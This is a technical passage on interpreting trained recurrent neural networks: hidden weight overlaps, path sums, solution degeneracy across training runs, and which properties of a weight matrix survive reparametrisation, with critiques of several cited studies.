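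The invisible overlaps matter once training resumes. Gradient descent moves v partly along u, and u partly along v. A small step of v along u changes their overlap in proportion to the squared length of u. If G stands for the derivative of the loss with respect to an overlap, the overlap that controls the memory changes at a rate proportional to

```
-(|u|² + |v|²) G_vu  -  σ_mu G_vm  -  σ_zv G_zu
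```

where |u|² is the average squared entry of u. In the example, |u|² + |v|² is 1.64 for the left network and 5.64 for the right one. Through the first term, the same error therefore changes the right network's memory about 3.4 times as fast.

Ger and Barak showed this with two larger networks that had the same four visible overlaps but different invisible ones. The networks produced identical outputs, even when the input was noisy. Ger and Barak then trained both to output a fading memory of a random signal. The outputs diverged, and only one network's loss stalled on a plateau. Equations for the ten overlaps predicted both learning curves.

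Ger and Barak also describe the networks' hidden activity as indistinguishable. This holds for κ_m and κ_u, which measure how active the input and recurrent patterns are. Recordings of single units would differ, because each unit's activity also depends on its own entries in m and u.

Invisible overlaps can also preserve traces of earlier training. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of nonlinear networks, using the overlap equations instead of the full networks. The networks in each pair started out identical. One learned to remember the sign of the latest pulse and the other to add up a stimulus, and then both learned the same third task. Even with a little noise added, a classifier could tell from the invisible overlaps which task a network had learned first. With the same noise, it did no better than chance using the visible overlaps. A striking pattern in W may therefore be left over from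 a task the network no longer performs.

Some of these patterns matter when the units are nonlinear. With an S-shaped activation function, larger entries in u push units towards the flat parts of the curve, where their gain is lower. In a large network with normally distributed weights and a recurrent activity of 1, raising |u|² from 0.64 to 4.64 cuts the average gain from 0.71 to 0.35, which halves the effective overlap. Three of the six invisible overlaps become visible in this way: |m|², |u|² and the overlap of m with u.

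The three overlaps that stay invisible are consistent with Albertini and Sontag's theorem, which requires the networks' outputs to agree exactly. Ger and Barak's nonlinear theory is exact only in the limit of infinitely many units, so finite networks with equal visible overlaps can still differ slightly in their outputs.

### Adding up paths from input to output

If a connection's effect depends on the rest of the network, one remedy is to follow whole paths from the inputs to the outputs. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, multiply the weights along each path and add up the products. A network with two inputs, A and B, two linear hidden units and two outputs shows what this can reveal:

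```
W_in = +1  +1     W = +0.5 +0.5     W_out = +0.5 +0.5
       +1  -1         +0.5 +0.5             +0.5 -0.5
```

All entries of W are equal, so nothing in it suggests that the network treats A and B differently. Four paths that use one recurrent connection lead from input A to the first output, through either hidden unit at each of two steps. Each contributes 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 1. The four such paths from input B to the first output contribute +0.25, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which cancel. The corresponding paths from either input to the second output also cancel.

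Paths with no recurrent connection carry A to the first output and B to the second, each with a total weight of 1. The first output adds up all the values of A so far, while the second gives only the latest value of B. The total weights of the paths with n recurrent steps are the entries of W_out W^n W_in.

Sharma and colleagues trained networks with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs on sequences of five steps. The inputs formed four modules of four, and all inputs in a module were noisy measurements of the same number. The outputs had to report these numbers or combine them across modules. For each task, the researchers derived how strongly each input should affect each output and compared this 16 × 16 table with W and with the path sum, in which longer paths counted for less. They averaged the correlations over ten networks per task:

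| Task | Correlation of W with the expected table | Correlation of the path sum |
|---|---|---|
| Average each module | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Subtract neighbouring modules | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Add modules cumulatively | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Multiply modules cumulatively | 0.03 | 0.92 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the weights alone do not reveal the structure of the task. They expected to see blocks in W for the averaging task but saw none. They do not mention reordering the hidden units before the comparison. The inputs and outputs have a fixed order, but hidden unit 5 has no particular relation to input 5 or output 5, so any blocks in W could be scattered across the matrix.

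Even a perfectly modular matrix would score low if its units were listed in random order. Suppose W consists of four 4 × 4 blocks of ones, with zeros elsewhere. Shuffling the units leaves the 16 self-connections on the diagonal, where the expected table also has ones. Of the other 48 ones, an average of 9.6 land inside the expected blocks by chance. The average correlation is then 0.20, close to the measured 0.24, so the low score is compatible with perfect blocks. Sharma and colleagues themselves attribute some leftover blocks in one of their path sums to the "same structured" recurrent matrix. A fairer test would sort the hidden units of each network separately, by the module from which they receive the most input.

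The path sum needs no such sorting, because reordering the hidden units changes W_in, W and W_out in ways that cancel. The changes also cancel under rescaling, sign flips and any other invertible change of variables. For a linear network, W_out W^n W_in is the output's response to an input n steps earlier. A linear network that does the averaging task well must therefore produce nearly the expected table, whatever mechanism it uses. The high correlations are thus much stronger evidence of what the networks compute than of how they compute it.

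The path sum also leaves out the activation function. In the four-unit winner-takes-all network, it would include the inhibition between the groups but not the silencing of the loser, which depends on ReLU. The multiplication task shows the same limit. The effect of one factor on a product depends on the other factors, and these effects cancel on average because the module means average zero. The expected table is therefore empty except for the block linking the first module to its own output, so a correlation of 0.92 with that table is no evidence about multiplication.

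We can learn more about timing by separating the paths by length. In a variant of the averaging task, every second input contained only noise. Modules were clear in paths of the lengths that carried signal, but weak in the others. Sharma and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on path sums instead of individual weights. These networks had larger weights but much smaller path sums, and their best test error was lower. Large weights are therefore a poor guide to how strongly an input affects an output.

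### Comparing many networks trained on one task

A single network cannot show which of its features the task requires. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks differed in architecture, activation function, size, penalty on the weights and random starting point.

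The shape of the activity varied with the architecture and activation function. One common measure of similarity looks for a linear transformation that aligns two networks' activity. By this measure, a trained network could be more similar to an untrained network of the same type than to a trained network of another type. The arrangement of fixed points varied much less. In a task that required remembering three binary values, networks of all types typically had eight stable states, one for each combination of values, and unstable fixed points that directed the activity from one stable state to another.

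This agreement is slightly overstated because the comparison left out networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. These were less than 10% of the total, but they were the most likely to have a different arrangement. The study compared the networks' activity and fixed points, but not their weight matrices.

Other tasks produce more variety. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained networks with identical settings and found qualitatively different solutions. When they reduced each network's dynamics to a graph, there were only a few types. Activity recorded during ordinary trials only partly predicted a network's type.

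In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked what makes trained networks more or less alike. *Degeneracy* is the existence of different weights that produce the same function. The researchers trained 3,400 tanh networks on four tasks, usually 50 for each setting, and stopped training each network when its error reached a fixed level. They then compared the networks' dynamics, recurrent weights and errors on trials longer than those used in training.

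| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Training that reshapes internal features more | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring low rank or few connections | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Harder tasks had more channels, a longer delay or an additional output. The result for larger networks holds when the amount of feature learning stays the same. Otherwise, larger networks often change their internal features less during training, which can make their dynamics less alike.

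The finding that harder tasks lead to less similar weights should be treated with caution. Huang and colleagues reordered the units to bring two matrices as close together as possible, but did not allow for sign flips. Flipping each unit with probability one half changes the sign of about half the entries between units. Before any reordering, the two versions of the same network are about as far apart as two unrelated random matrices of the same size. Doubling all the weights in two networks also doubles the distance between them. Harder tasks moved the weights further from their starting values, so some of the increase in distance may come from larger weights rather than more varied arrangements.

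### Agreement that comes from training

Finding the same mechanism in every network trained from a different random starting point does not show that the task requires it, because the networks all share a training method. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, show this for a very simple task in which a linear network receives a brief pulse and has to output the pulse's size after a fixed delay. Its output at other times does not matter.

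If the network has to keep its weights small, the best recurrent matrix is a single pattern aligned with the output weights. Except at short delays, the pattern's overlap with itself is almost 1, so the pulse persists. If the network has to keep its total activity small instead, a long chain of patterns works much better. Each pattern drives the next more strongly, so a faint signal grows as it travels and becomes large only near the moment of recall. Making the chain ten times as long, with suitable weights, cuts the total activity to about a tenth.

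Both networks perform the task, but one has a rank-1 matrix and the other a high-rank matrix. Recorded activity would not reveal this difference clearly, because its effective number of dimensions stayed small whichever of the two penalties was stronger. It grew only when Qian and Pehlevan also penalised sensitivity to noise. In the chain-like networks trained without that penalty, the patterns that contributed most to the variance were not the ones that most influenced the output. Noise inside the network does distinguish the chain-like networks from those with a single persistent pattern, because the chain-like networks amplify it.

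Ordinary training that starts from small weights leads to something close to the single persistent pattern. Someone who trained fifty networks this way could find the same mechanism every time and wrongly conclude that memory requires it. The penalties that made Huang and colleagues' networks more alike may likewise have done so by favouring one of several possible solutions.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes training networks with a penalty for resembling networks found earlier. The resulting dynamics differed from those of ordinarily trained networks far more than the ordinary networks differed from one another. Changing only the random starting point therefore explores a small part of the possible solutions.

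### Learned structure in a matrix that looks random

A trained matrix can also look random even though training has changed how the network works. In *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of large networks in which one parameter controls how much training reshapes the recurrent weights. The networks range from those where W stays random and only the output weights learn the task to those where W contains strong task-specific structure.

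In a network of N units, the random part of each weight has a typical size of about 1/√N, while the learned part is about 1/N. With 1,024 units, random weights are around 0.03. A learned pattern whose overlap with itself is 1.5 adds about 0.0015 to a typical entry, roughly a twentieth of the random part. The learned part would not be visible in a picture of the matrix or a histogram of its entries.

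Although each entry of the learned part is tiny, the learned part has a larger effect than the random part because its contributions add up. Suppose all 1,024 units have activities of size 1 that match the pattern. A receiving unit then gets about 1,024 × 0.0015 = 1.5 from the learned part. The random contributions have mixed signs and mostly cancel, leaving about √1,024 × 0.03, or roughly 1.

The difference is much clearer in the eigenvalues of W. As in Jarne and Caruso's networks, most fill a disc, and a few outside it are linked to the task. When Clark and colleagues trained networks to produce one cycle of a sine wave, a pair of eigenvalues left the disc as training changed W more strongly. All the networks learned the cycle, but after the trained period only those with enough learned structure kept oscillating, while the others became chaotic.

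In another task, networks of 1,024 units had to reproduce the activity of eight arm muscles during a monkey's reaches. Removing one of the outlying eigenvalues could greatly increase the error, while removing one from the disc made almost no difference. Clark and colleagues removed eigenvalues one at a time, so this test does not show whether the networks could do without the whole disc. Networks whose recurrent weights were almost entirely random also produced accurate muscle activity, by combining the varied signals that random connections generate. But their activity matched recordings from the monkey's motor cortex poorly. Networks with a moderate amount of learned structure matched the recordings much better.

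The near-randomness depends partly on how Clark and colleagues set up training. Their method adds noise to every update and penalises the sum of squared weights, and these two alone would produce normally distributed random weights. A different penalty can produce a very different result, as in Zucchet and colleagues' attention network, where most hidden units became unnecessary.

According to the theory, as networks grow, statistics of the whole population become the same in every run, while individual weights and units still differ between runs. If training with noise continues after the task is learned, the weights keep drifting but the output stays stable. A claim about how a particular unit responds may therefore stop being true of the same network later.

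### Choosing claims that survive

An interpretation of W should not depend on an arbitrary choice among equivalent sets of weights. The activation function determines which properties of W meet this requirement. In the table below, "yes" means the property stays the same when we follow each unit to its new position.

| Property | Reordering | Rescaling (ReLU) | Sign flips (tanh) | Any change of variables (linear) |
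|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one connection | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sign of one connection | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Product of the weights around one loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank and eigenvalues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Path sums from inputs to outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The properties at the bottom are the safest to report but give the least information about individual connections. A claim about a mechanism only has to hold under the changes that are possible in that kind of network. ARC's account of the running maximum does, because rescaling the two units changes their weights and activities, but a weighted sum of the two still equals the maximum.

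A claim that survives these changes may still not hold for other training runs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) warns that studying a single run can lead to "overly specific conclusions". Its networks learned to produce slow and fast rhythms, and they developed several internal structures for the same task. The units behind the slow theta rhythm largely remained relatively independent across runs, so a claim about that feature is more likely to hold in other runs than a claim about the whole circuit.

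Ten training runs are much better than one, but they can still miss a mechanism. If training produces an alternative mechanism a quarter of the time, ten runs have about a 6% chance of missing it. With fifty runs, that chance is less than one in a million. More runs with the same settings cannot reveal mechanisms that those settings never produce, so it also helps to vary the starting weights and penalties.

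To claim that a task requires a certain structure, researchers would need to rule out the alternatives. Talpir and Schneidman (2026), in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, came close to this for networks of four units that run for three steps. They tried all 4,096 possible wiring diagrams without self-connections on all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four binary inputs, with ten random starts for each combination. Different diagrams could learn the same function, but for most functions, only a small fraction of the diagrams succeeded. The sparsest diagrams that worked often had loops of two or three units. Such an exhaustive search is impossible for larger networks because the number of diagrams grows too fast, with more than a million already possible for five units.
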